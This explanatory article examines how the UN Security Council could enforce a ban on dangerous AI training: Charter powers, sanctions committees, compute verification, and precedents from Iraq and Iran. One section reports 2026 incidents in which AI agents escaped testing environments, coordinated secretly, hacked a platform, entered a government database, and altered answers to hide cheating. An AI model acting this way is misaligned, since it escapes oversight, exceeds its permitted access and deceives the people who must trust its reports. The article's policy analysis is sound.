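# How the UN Security Council could enforce a ban on dangerous AI programmes: sanctions, technical measures and their limits

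## What the Security Council can order, and what an AI violation would be

The United Nations Security Council is the only international body that can give legally binding orders to almost every government in the world. The Charter of the United Nations, its founding treaty, gives the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, along with powers it has used to embargo arms, freeze assets and authorise wars. The Council has never used those powers against an artificial intelligence (AI) programme, and so far has mostly held discussions about technology. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by the independent monitoring group Security Council Report, counts 23 Council meetings on technology between late 2016 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of them informal.

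The Council has fifteen members with one vote each. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats, and the General Assembly, which includes all UN members, elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision needs nine votes in favour. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains that nine votes are enough on procedural questions, but that any permanent member can veto a substantive proposal by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a proposal but does not want to block it can abstain. Under the practice described in the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, the proposal still passes if nine other members support it. On 17 September 2026 the United States proposed extending the work of the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran by another year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained,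 and Russia and China voted against, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The proposal therefore failed, though the sanctions themselves stayed in force.

### What the Charter allows

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". This obligation does not extend to the advice the Council also often issues. A paragraph of a resolution that opens with "decides" is binding, while one that opens with "calls upon" is usually only a recommendation.

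The Security Council's coercive powers are set out in Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, Articles 39 to 51. Under Article 39, the Council must determine that a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" exists before it can order sanctions or authorise force. A threat to the peace is the lowest of these findings and the only plausible one for an AI programme that has not yet harmed anybody. The Council can interpret the term broadly. Security Council Report describes such findings as political rather than strictly legal, and the Council has made one about an Ebola outbreak. A government could not rely on the Charter's rule that the UN stays out of domestic affairs, because Article 2 exempts Chapter VII enforcement from that rule.

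Article 40 lets the Council act before it has decided what to do. It can call on those involved to comply with provisional measures, which do not affect anyone's legal claims. The Council must take account of any failure to comply. In an AI case, the obvious provisional measure would be to stop the suspect work and leave the machines as they are until someone has inspected them.

Article 41 gives the Council its power to impose sanctions. It covers measures short of armed force and lists as examples the "complete or partial interruption of economic relations", the cutting of "rail, sea, air, postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", and the breaking-off of diplomatic relations. The list predates digital networks, but it is open-ended. Security Council Report notes that some lawyers find in "other means of communication" at least textual support for measures against such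 networks. A ban on selling computing services to a state over the internet might not need that reading, because it would interrupt economic relations in the ordinary sense.

If the Council considers that such measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces, including a blockade. The words "would be" mean the Council need not try sanctions first. It is debatable whether the article also covers a cyber operation, which does not take place in the air, at sea or on land.

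### How a sanctions regime runs

The Council has no customs officers or standing army, so member states carry out its decisions under Article 48. If this causes a state special economic problems, as it might for a large chip exporter, Article 50 gives that state only a right to consult the Council about them. The system that has developed around Article 41 is a way to get more than 190 governments to do roughly the same thing and to find out which of them have not.

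A sanctions regime starts with a resolution that sets out the measures and whom they target. *The Changing Face of UN Sanctions*, by the UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs, counted 14 regimes in 2025, excluding the one on Iran. Arms embargoes, asset freezes and travel bans are the most common measures; some regimes add commodity bans, limits on technical assistance or powers to stop ships. The department distinguishes coercion, which puts pressure on the target until it changes its behaviour, from constraint, which denies it the means to misbehave, and from signalling. Constraint would probably matter most for AI, because a government convinced that a model will bring it military superiority may tolerate severe economic harm, but it cannot train the model without chips.

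Embargoes already cover some components as well as finished weapons. For example, the sanctions on Al-Shabaab, an armed group in Somalia, cover both weapons and the parts for improvised bombs. On 30 November 2026 the Council renewed its investigators' mandate and the permission to intercept ships, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews mandate of expert panel assisting Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee* (2026).

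The Council hands day-to-day control of sanctions to a committee. According to a United Nations fact sheet, all fifteen Council members sit on each committee, and an elected member usually chairs it. The committee handles the list of people and companies whose assets states must freeze or whose travel they must bar, including additions, removals and requests for exemptions. It normally works by consensus, so one member can hold up a case.

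In 2026 the Council could not agree on who would chair its sanctions committees. China and Russia deny that the sanctions on Iran, which the Council had lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal, lawfully came back in September 2025, and they refused to accept an Iran committee in the yearly package of chairmanships. Their opponents insisted on including it. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reported in August that no committee had an agreed chair. In the meantime, whichever member held the Council's presidency handled the urgent work, chiefly exemptions and new listing requests. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says that committees went without briefings from their own experts between reports.

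Those experts form the panel of experts, a small group of independent investigators who gather and report evidence of breaches. In the DPPA count, nine such groups served ten of the 14 committees. The Secretary-General proposed members for the Iran panel, but the Associated Press reported that they had still not been approved when the September veto came. Expiry dates also matter a lot. The sanctions on Mali ended in August 2023 because the Council could not agree to renew them, whereas the Iran sanctions needed no renewal and so stayed in force even without monitors.

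The UN Charter places obligations on states and does not bind companies directly. A chip maker or a cloud provider (a firm that rents out computing power over the internet) answers to the law of the countries where it operates. Some countries have standing rules that bring UN decisions into national law automatically. When the committee on Islamic State and Al-Qaida amended its sanctions list on 20 November 2026, the change took effect in Canada at once under existing regulations, according to a notice in Mr. Sanctions' *November 20, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog. A government without such rules has to write them, and a reluctant one can delay in many ways.

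### Frontier AI, compute and model weights

AI has no universally agreed definition. According to Security Council Report, UN documents generally use the term for systems that learn, solve problems, make predictions and perform tasks thought to require something like human intelligence. That definition covers spam filters and chess programs, so a ban would need a narrower target. The usual candidate is frontier AI, a loose name for the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Here, "model" means the trained system itself. Recent models can work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks using other software.

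Developers train a model by running vast quantities of text and other data through it while a program gradually adjusts the numbers that determine its output. Those numbers are the model weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, and when training ends they can be stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and copying the file leaves the original in place.

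Compute is the computing power that all this takes, counted either in chips or in operations, the elementary calculations that chips perform. For a training run the arithmetic is simple:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × running time in seconds

If 30,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 (a thousand trillion) operations a second, ran at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, they would perform about 10^26 operations. Half as many chips would do the same in 200 days. If a treaty capped only the size of a run, a state could therefore still reach the forbidden total with a modest data centre by running it for longer. Inspectors would need to know how long the chips had been running as well as how many there were.

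Chips are easier to embargo than model weights. Advanced chips are expensive physical objects that need a great deal of electricity and cooling, so states can count them, refuse to sell them or seize them at a border, whereas weights can be sent abroad over a network connection. Answering a question also takes far less compute than training the model, so an embargo imposed after training leaves the target with a working model and the chips to run it.

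### Where a ban could come from

A state violates international law only if it breaches an obligation, so using a lot of compute is not in itself a violation. The obligation could come from a treaty, a rule that the Council makes for all states, or a demand that it addresses to one state.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but those states can settle the technical detail among themselves and set up inspectors to check compliance. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty do this through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the first paragraph of Resolution 1887 of 2009, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), any breach of non-proliferation duties goes to the Council, which decides whether it amounts to a threat to the peace. A breach therefore does not trigger sanctions automatically. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement, but it could not remove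 the Council's discretion.

No treaty now in force bans a class of AI development. The closest negotiations concern autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe more than ten years of talks in which support has grown among governments for banning weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war and restricting the rest. In 2025 governments were still arguing over whether the definition should include the word "lethal". That September, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate an instrument, while others held that existing law is enough. The mandate for the talks ends in 2026, and any protocol would take effect only six months after twenty states had consented to it. Even then, it would cover a type of weapon and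 not the training of general-purpose models.

Other agreements do not ban dangerous AI programmes either. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it only asks parties to assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or ban. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop biological weapons by any means, including AI, but it does not outlaw an AI model that helped design one. Draft treaties on advanced AI include one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit group in California, but no government has adopted it.

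The Council could also impose a rule on every state, as it did in resolution 1540 of 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. States do not have to ratify such a rule, and it binds even governments that would never have signed a treaty. Many violations would then be a state's failure to pass or enforce a law against the forbidden kind of training.

A demand to a single state is the Council's narrowest instrument and probably its quickest. In 2006 the Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not in itself forbid. The order created the obligation, and Article 25 of the UN Charter made it binding without Iran's consent. A similar resolution on AI would only have to describe one programme, so diplomats would not need to define dangerous AI in general. But the target state would object that other countries are training similar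 models undisturbed, and without a general standard the Council would have trouble answering.

### A closed data centre

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and one party breaks the limit in a new data centre. The data centre has 60,000 chips of the kind described above, enough to reach the limit in about seven weeks. When inspectors ask to visit, the government replies that the building is a military site and keeps them out.

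If the treaty gives inspectors a right of access, this state has broken two obligations. If it had never joined the treaty, it would have broken neither, and the Council would have to rely on a rule for all states, if one existed, or order this state to stop and let inspectors in. Defying that order would breach the Charter whatever the building contained. If a private company owned the chips, the Council would still direct the order to the government, which would need a domestic law allowing it to shut down the company's machines. If the state were a permanent member, it could vote on its own case, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not from decisions under Chapter VII.

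The refusal is also easier to prove than the oversized training run, because it is public. The training run has to be inferred from chip purchases, electricity use and elapsed time, and that evidence has a possible innocent explanation. The same chips could be running an already trained model for its users, which can look much the same from outside the site.

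## From a suspected breach to a finding of a threat to the peace

The government with the closed data centre gave its accusers a fact they could prove when it turned the inspectors away. They would still have to bring the case to the Security Council and persuade it that the matter was serious enough for Chapter VII. Nuclear weapons cases have an established route to the Council. When someone notices suspicious activity, inspectors ask for an explanation and then for access, and if the answers are bad enough, the inspecting body refers the case to the Council. AI has no such route yet. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging governments to agree on common methods for evaluating and verifying the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

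### What could give a data centre away

At around $30,000 each, the 60,000 chips in the example would cost about $1.8 billion. Only a few companies make chips of that class, so inspectors would naturally start with their sales records. If the records included serial numbers and buyers had to report resales, inspectors could say with some confidence how many chips a country had bought openly. They would miss smuggled chips and any that the country made itself, and they would not learn how the chips had been used since delivery.

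Electricity use is harder to hide. With servers and cooling, a chip of this kind draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, so the site would need about 84 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 70,000 American homes. Satellites can pick out a substation and cooling plant of that size, and a cooperative power company could share its meter readings. The pattern of use also gives a slight indication of what the chips are doing, because training tends to keep thousands of them busy together for weeks, whereas user demand usually rises and falls with the time of day. But an operator who expects scrutiny can mix the two kinds of work or run meaningless calculations at night. Power data could therefore make the Council fairly sure that the chips were running, but much less sure that they were training a model.

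The next step is to ask the government what the site is for. Even a dishonest answer is useful, because it commits the government to a story that can be checked. If it says the data centre serves customers, there should be customers, invoices and a lot of network traffic leaving the building. In 1992, for example, North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The agency's samples suggested it had done so several times. When inspectors then asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused and said they were military.

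Only an inspection could establish what the chips had been doing. Inspectors could count them, examine the links between them and read the logs. Because an operator can forge logs, one proposed method checks them by repeating part of the training. During every large training run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model weights and records the data used. Inspectors pick a stretch between two saved copies, repeat the calculation on their own chips and check that they get nearly the same weights. If they do, the logged run happened, and the chips that did it were not free to do anything else at the time. If the operator can account for every hour of every chip, there was no time left to use those chips for a secret run.

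The accounts would have to be nearly complete, though. If the operator could not explain what a quarter of the site's chips had been doing, those chips could have reached 10^26 operations in about 193 days. The method also doesn't cover buildings that the inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors would probably need an insider or a spy to tell them where to look. An engineer who left the project could do this. A single witness may be mistaken or have a grudge, so testimony is most useful when it includes something inspectors can check, such as a purchase order or an address. Intelligence agencies may have better evidence than anyone else, perhaps intercepted messages or a stolen copy of the training logs, but they rarely want to reveal how they got it. Council members who do not already trust the government presenting the evidence then have little reason to believe it.

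### Inspectors and intelligence in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council ordered Iraq in resolution 687 to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created an inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to supervise the disarmament, while the IAEA dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme. Over the next seven years UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent.

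The biological programme is the closest match to an AI case, because Iraq denied for four years that it had an offensive one. UNSCOM found evidence of it in Iraq's imports. Iraq had bought tens of tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, and its hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of that. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had also put the agents into weapons. Chip records could give inspectors a similar discrepancy to pursue, but would probably not lead to a confession.

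Iraq obstructed the UNSCOM inspectors and accused them of spying. They left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and weeks later American newspapers reported that Washington had used UNSCOM to collect its own intelligence. An AI inspectorate would face the same suspicion from the start, and the suspicion would be partly justified, because anyone who can check a training run in detail can probably also learn how a rival builds its models.

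UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, entered Iraq in November 2002 and carried out roughly 700 inspections at some 400 sites in under four months. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but it did find missiles that flew further than the Council allowed, and began destroying them. On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented intercepted conversations, satellite photographs and defectors' accounts to the Council as evidence of hidden weapons. A month later the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told members that documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were not authentic. The United States and Britain gave up on a further resolution and invaded without one. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

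The inspectors had been closer to the truth than the intelligence agencies, but the war went ahead anyway. Any government that now brings secret evidence to the Council has to overcome the distrust left by Powell's presentation. Iraq had made its own position worse by destroying many of its weapons in secret and keeping poor records, so it could not prove that they were gone. A state that claimed to have deleted a banned model would find this at least as hard to prove, because a copy of the weights can fit on a pocket-sized drive.

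### Who can send a case to the Council

The Council can take up a suspected breach without a referral from a treaty body. Article 34 of the UN Charter lets it investigate any situation that might lead to international friction, and any member state can bring it a dispute. A referral adds a record compiled by someone other than the accuser. The rules on referral differ a good deal between nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

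| Rule | Who can send the case | Duty or choice | Who gathers the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute, Article XII.C | The Board of Governors (35 states), by majority vote | Must report non-compliance that it finds | IAEA inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XII | The Conference of all member states | Must pass on "cases of particular gravity" | International inspectors |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article VI | Any single member state | May complain, and should attach its evidence | The accuser, unless the Council opens an investigation |

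The nuclear rule looks the strictest. Under the Statute of the IAEA, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and "shall report" it to the Council and the General Assembly. No state has a veto on the Board. Separately, Article III.B.4 requires the agency to notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence, even without a finding of non-compliance. But the Board decides when to make a finding, and states on the Board have political reasons to delay. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted only six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history. One was North Korea's, which the Board reported to the Council in April 1993, after the refusal over the two sites. The next month the Council called on North Korea to honour its obligations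 but imposed no sanctions.

Chemical weapons cases pass through more stages before they reach the Security Council. Under *Article XII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, if a state ignores a request to fix a problem, the Conference can suspend its rights under the treaty, and for serious breaches it can recommend collective measures to the members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, has also investigated who was behind particular attacks. It did this for Syria jointly with the UN until 2017, when the Council failed to renew the joint team's mandate. The OPCW's members then voted to create their own team, which in 2020 found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces were responsible for several attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*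 describes this as the organisation's first formal charge that a member had used chemical weapons. An AI treaty would need investigators who answer to its own members, because a single veto can end the mandate of investigators who depend on the Council, as happened to the panel of experts on North Korea in 2024.

The biological treaty has no inspectors. Russia became the first state to use the treaty's complaint clause in October 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia proposed a commission of all fifteen Council members, to report by the end of November. Russia and China voted in favour, the three Western permanent members voted against and the ten elected members abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022). With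 only two votes in favour, the proposal would have failed even if no member had a veto.

A government that accused a rival of secret AI training based on its own intelligence would probably hear most of the arguments that Council members made about Russia's complaint. Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case" before any formal investigation. Norway went through Russia's documents, found mostly Russia's own assertions and interpretations, and objected to the accuser drafting the resolution on its own complaint. Mexico thought 28 days was too short for a serious investigation. China said the questions deserved answers and nobody should block the inquiry.

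### Iran's file, from Vienna to resolution 1696

Iran is the fullest example of this sequence. ElBaradei first reported its secret nuclear activities in 2003. The Board formally found Iran in non-compliance only on 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to one, with twelve abstentions, including Russia and China. The arms-control journalist Kerr noted in *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures* that the Board left open when it would notify the Council. According to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006), supporters of the finding held back the referral that September, and again in November, to give Iran another chance at diplomacy.

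In January 2006 Iran removed the agency's seals from its enrichment sites and resumed research on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Russia and China then agreed to support reporting Iran to the Council, on condition that the Council took no action before the Board's March meeting. On 4 February the Board voted for the report by 27 to three, with five abstentions. Iran responded by ending its voluntary cooperation, and the agency had to take down every camera and seal that the basic inspection agreement did not require, as Kerr recounted in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, so inspectors could see less of the programme just as the Council took it up. In the operative paragraph, reproduced in JURIST's *Iran nuclear program referral resolution [IAEA]* (2006), the Board asked ElBaradei to send the Council the list of steps it required of Iran, along with all the agency's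 reports and resolutions on the subject.

The Council began with a statement on 29 March that repeated the Board's requests. On 31 July it adopted resolution 1696 by 14 votes to one. The text, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006), gave Iran one month to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, including research and development, with verification by the IAEA. If Iran did not comply, the Council stated its intention to adopt measures under Article 41. Qatar, which voted against, wanted to give Iran a few more days to answer an offer from six governments. According to RFE/RL's *Security Council Orders Iran To End Nuclear Work*, the United States and three European governments had reportedly pressed for sanctions that would take effect automatically if Iran missed the deadline, but the final text only required the Council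 to consider the question again.

The Council based the demand on modest evidence. It relied on the agency being "unable to conclude that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities" in Iran after three years of trying, and did not say that Iran was building a bomb. This precedent would help greatly in an AI case, since inspectors kept out of a data centre can truthfully say that they are unable to rule out an undeclared training run.

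The legal basis was also modest. The Council acted under Article 40, which covers provisional measures, and referred to "proliferation risks" without expressly finding a threat to the peace. The American ambassador called Iran's pursuit of nuclear weapons a direct threat, Iran's representative replied that a peaceful programme threatened nobody, and Russia stressed that the resolution ruled out military force. The United States and Russia could both accept wording that left the question open. Iran could not, but it had no vote. The first sanctions resolution, that December, did not expressly find a threat to the peace either, so the finding was at most implied.

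Iran's main legal argument was that the Non-Proliferation Treaty protected its right to peaceful nuclear technology and that its earlier suspension had been voluntary. The Carnegie Endowment (2006), a research institute in Washington, replied that the resolution superseded those arguments, whatever their merits before July 2006. A government with a large AI industry would no doubt make a similar argument about its right to technology, and the Council could give the same answer.

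The main problem is the Council's slow pace. It took 177 days after the Board's referral to make a binding demand. The data centre in the example needs about 48 days to reach the forbidden limit, so it could have finished three oversized runs in that time and started a fourth. Even a one-month deadline would leave time for more than half a run.

The treaty side has not become faster since. On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. The report rested on a finding of non-compliance from 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Between the finding and the report, Iran shut the inspectors out of the damaged sites, and the agency lost track of much of a stock of 440.9 kilograms of highly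 enriched uranium. This time Russia and China voted against, and Murphy thought concrete action by the Council unlikely. An AI treaty could remove part of the delay by requiring the inspectorate to report any refusal of access within days, without a vote.

### How far a "threat to the peace" stretches

The UN Charter does not define a "threat to the peace". *Interpretation of Article 39 of the UN Charter (Threat to the Peace)* (de la Serna Galván, 2011) describes how the Security Council widened its use of the term after 1990 to cover civil wars, human rights violations and terrorism. Until resolution 1373, each finding of a threat concerned a situation in a particular place. In that resolution, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council treated international terrorism in general as a threat. It did the same for the spread of weapons of mass destruction in resolution 1540.

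In a statement from their summit on 31 January 1992, the Council's members had already called the proliferation of all weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace and security. They also promised to work against the spread of technology for researching or making such weapons, and to take appropriate measures over violations that the IAEA reported to them. The statement was not binding, but it made later cases easier to argue because a government no longer had to show that an attack was imminent. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen might count as a proliferation threat, and France made a similar argument in the Council's September 2026 briefing on frontier AI. It is harder to apply this reasoning to a model that is dangerous because its developers may lose control of it.

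The Ebola case comes closer to that kind of danger. In resolution 2177 of 2014, the Council determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although no government had attacked anyone and nobody was to blame. Members were more careful about COVID-19. Resolution 2532 of 2020, as quoted by Security Council Report, described the pandemic only as "likely to endanger" international peace. That wording comes from Chapter VI, which does not provide for sanctions. The Ebola resolution contained no sanctions either, and the Council mostly used it to ask governments for help. Members may therefore find it fairly easy to call an AI danger a threat to the peace, as long as they are not asked to do much about it.

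No precedent deals with a computer model, and the Council has given the subject little thought. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict: Aware but Unwired*, a study from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, concludes that the implications of AI for findings under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". It also found that the Council has no regular access to technical expertise on AI risks and that responsibility for those risks is hard to attribute through its existing mechanisms. The study recommends that members clarify how AI relates to Article 39 and hold recurring briefings, but considers it unlikely that the permanent members will agree on a new body for the subject.

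The Council could still find that an AI programme threatens the peace, and no court routinely reviews such findings. But governments cannot tell in advance what would count as a threat, and Council members would have to work out their positions during a crisis, without technical advisers of their own and with the accused state and its allies present.

### A data centre, a company and a swarm of agents

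The case of the closed data centre is much like Iran's in 2006, with a report from inspectors and a demand that the Council could make binding. It is weakest in explaining why a big training run endangers other countries. Most governments accept that enriched uranium can become a bomb, but they disagree about what a model trained with 10^26 operations can do. Treaty drafters could help by stating in the treaty that the parties regard runs above the limit as a danger to international peace, so that the Council would not have to settle the science itself.

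A first resolution on this case could closely follow Resolution 1696 and turn the provisional measures under Article 40 into a binding demand, but the deadline would have to be days rather than a month. Members might also want to forbid moving the weights, though inspectors would struggle to check that.

Now suppose that a private company had secretly carried out the run on chips rented in three countries, without any of the three governments knowing. The evidence might be better, because cloud providers keep billing records and have little reason to protect a customer who has deceived them. But responsibility would be less clear. In its discussion of cyber operations, Security Council Report explains that identifying the culprit is not enough to hold a state responsible. Other states have to show a clear connection between the culprit and the state, such as control or funding, or at least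 that the government knew about the activity and tolerated it.

Under Article 39, however, the Council can find a threat to the peace without finding any state at fault, as it did in the Ebola resolution. It could order all three governments to shut down the company's work and report back. A government that complied would probably face no further action. If a government did nothing, it could no longer plead ignorance, and it would be in breach of the order whether or not it was responsible for the original run.

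The incidents of 2026 involved no prohibited AI programme. In July a swarm of AI agents built by the American company OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI documented the incident, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The same day, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Security Council members that agents from leading companies had launched coordinated cyberattacks, contrary to their instructions, and altered their answers to hide their cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He asked for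 a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.

In most cyber cases, attackers hide behind other people's machines, so investigators may trace the machine without learning who gave the orders. In these incidents, investigators could name the developer, but no government is known to have ordered the attacks. The reported harm, to one company's platform and one government database, was small compared with that of an epidemic. The Council could still have called the incidents a threat to the peace, but it would have had to rely on a forecast of what more capable agents might do next, and the companies hold most of the evidence for such a forecast. Requesting an investigation under Article 34 would have been more realistic, because the Council can open one without finding a threat to the peace.

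The comparison with Ebola would become strong if an agent spread across borders and disabled hospitals or power grids, and its developer could not stop it. Every state would be exposed, and none could deal with it alone. The Council would first demand that the developer's home government shut down the systems it could reach and share what the developer knew. For the agents of July 2026, that government would have been the United States, which could have vetoed the demand.

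## Cutting off technology and money

After Iran let the deadline of 31 August 2006 pass, the Council imposed its first sanctions on the country. Resolution 1737, adopted on 23 December, ordered all states to stop supplying goods and know-how for enriching uranium or for building missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon. Such orders are technology-transfer sanctions. They have to describe the forbidden goods precisely enough for a customs officer to recognise them, but broadly enough that the buyer cannot just order a slightly different product. The Council has tried several ways of doing this in its sanctions on Iran, North Korea and Iraq, and an embargo on an AI programme could borrow most of its clauses from those sanctions.

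### Lists and catch-all clauses

The Council took its lists of nuclear and missile goods from groups of exporting countries. When it first imposed sanctions on North Korea, in resolution 1718 of October 2006, its list of missile goods was the United Nations' *List of items, materials, equipment, goods and technology* (2006). That list was the technical annex of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict missile exports. Officials in the main exporting countries already knew it well. China voted for the sanctions although it was not a member of the group.

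An AI embargo would have fewer existing export-control lists to draw on. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), covers some fast computers and chip-making tools. It has no list for frontier AI itself, and any member, including Russia, can block an addition.

Resolution 1737 banned goods made for nuclear work outright, but banned many dual-use goods only if the exporting state determined that they would contribute to the forbidden activities. Because no list can include every pump and machine tool that a weapons programme might need, a catch-all clause applied the same test to unlisted goods. In 2010 resolution 1929 changed the test from "would contribute" to "could contribute", so an exporter no longer had to be nearly certain about the buyer's plans. It also barred Iran from buying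 stakes in uranium mining and sensitive nuclear businesses abroad, which would otherwise have been an easy way to acquire the technology.

The catch-all for North Korea is broader still. Resolution 2270, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2016), requires states to block any item that they determine could help the country's nuclear, missile or other weapons programmes, or help it evade the sanctions. A separate clause covers any item, except food and medicine, that could directly strengthen the country's armed forces.

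These clauses depend on someone in the exporting country becoming suspicious of an ordinary shipment. The Philippine Bureau of Customs' *United Nations Security Council Res. No. 2270* (2016) repeated the armed-forces clause almost word for word, which left customs officers to work out which trucks or computers it covered. Companies get similar notices. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *Shipping Circular No. 23 of 2017* (2017) advised shipowners, managers and masters to comply fully with two new North Korea resolutions and attached the texts. A manufacturer usually knows far more than a customs officer about what its product can do, so a catch-all probably works best where manufacturers fear prosecution.

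Under Resolution 2270, the embargo also covers goods sent to or from North Korea for repair, servicing, testing or reverse-engineering, even if they never change owner, and the travel ban covers people who travel to do such work. To keep the lists current, the Council told the sanctions committee to update one of them within 60 days and then every year. Nine months later, the Council ordered a new list of dual-use goods for conventional arms. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Strengthens Sanctions on Democratic Republic of Korea* (2016), the committee had fifteen days to adopt the list, and if it failed, the Council would complete it within another seven. An AI embargo would need a similar deadline, because otherwise one committee member could keep new chips off the list by not agreeing.

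### Students and joint research

Know-how is harder to embargo than machines, and the Council was cautious about restricting it at first. Arms Control Today's *UN Security Council Sanctions Iran* reports that an October 2006 draft of resolution 1737 would have banned specialised teaching of Iranians in subjects useful to the nuclear and missile programmes. The final text only called on states to be vigilant and prevent such teaching. It did limit the IAEA's technical help to Iran, mostly to humanitarian purposes such as medicine and farming.

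Ten years later the Council made the teaching ban binding for North Korea. Resolution 2270 requires states to prevent specialised teaching of North Koreans in disciplines that could help the weapons programmes, including "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences". Resolution 2321, adopted that November, added electrical engineering, materials science and other fields. A course on training large AI models could arguably already fall under the ban if it could help someone design a warhead.

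Resolution 2321 also suspended scientific and technical cooperation with people who represent North Korea or have its official sponsorship. Medical exchanges are exempt. For nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing, the committee must first decide that a project is harmless. In other fields, the host state can decide this itself if it notifies the committee in advance. This rule would suit AI better than the teaching ban, because a student's nationality is poor evidence that they work for a secret programme.

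### Permission case by case

The Council built a permit system for Iraq. It had embargoed almost all trade with the country in 1990, and later let Iraq sell oil and spend much of the money on civilian goods through accounts that the UN controlled. Members of the sanctions committee could put contracts on hold, which delayed many of them. In May 2002, resolution 1409 made approval the default. UN officials checked the goods and let them through unless they were on the Goods Review List, a catalogue of about 300 pages of items that the committee had to consider. Military goods remained banned.

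The procedure, reproduced in *Security Council Revises Iraqi Sanctions List* (2002), worked as follows:

1. The exporting government sent in the contract with full technical specifications, and a UN office had ten working days to register it.
2. Experts from UNMOVIC and the IAEA had ten working days to look for listed goods. If they did nothing in that time, the sale counted as approved.
3. If they found a listed item, the exporting government had ten working days to ask them to reconsider. The rest of the contract could go ahead.
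4. The committee then had ten working days to approve the item, attach conditions, refuse it or ask for more information. Its silence also counted as approval.

A listed item could therefore get through in about eight weeks, unless someone asked a question. The UN also controlled payment, because it paid the exporter from Iraq's oil money only after its agents confirmed that the goods had arrived. The state in the AI example would be spending its own money, so a committee would not control payment.

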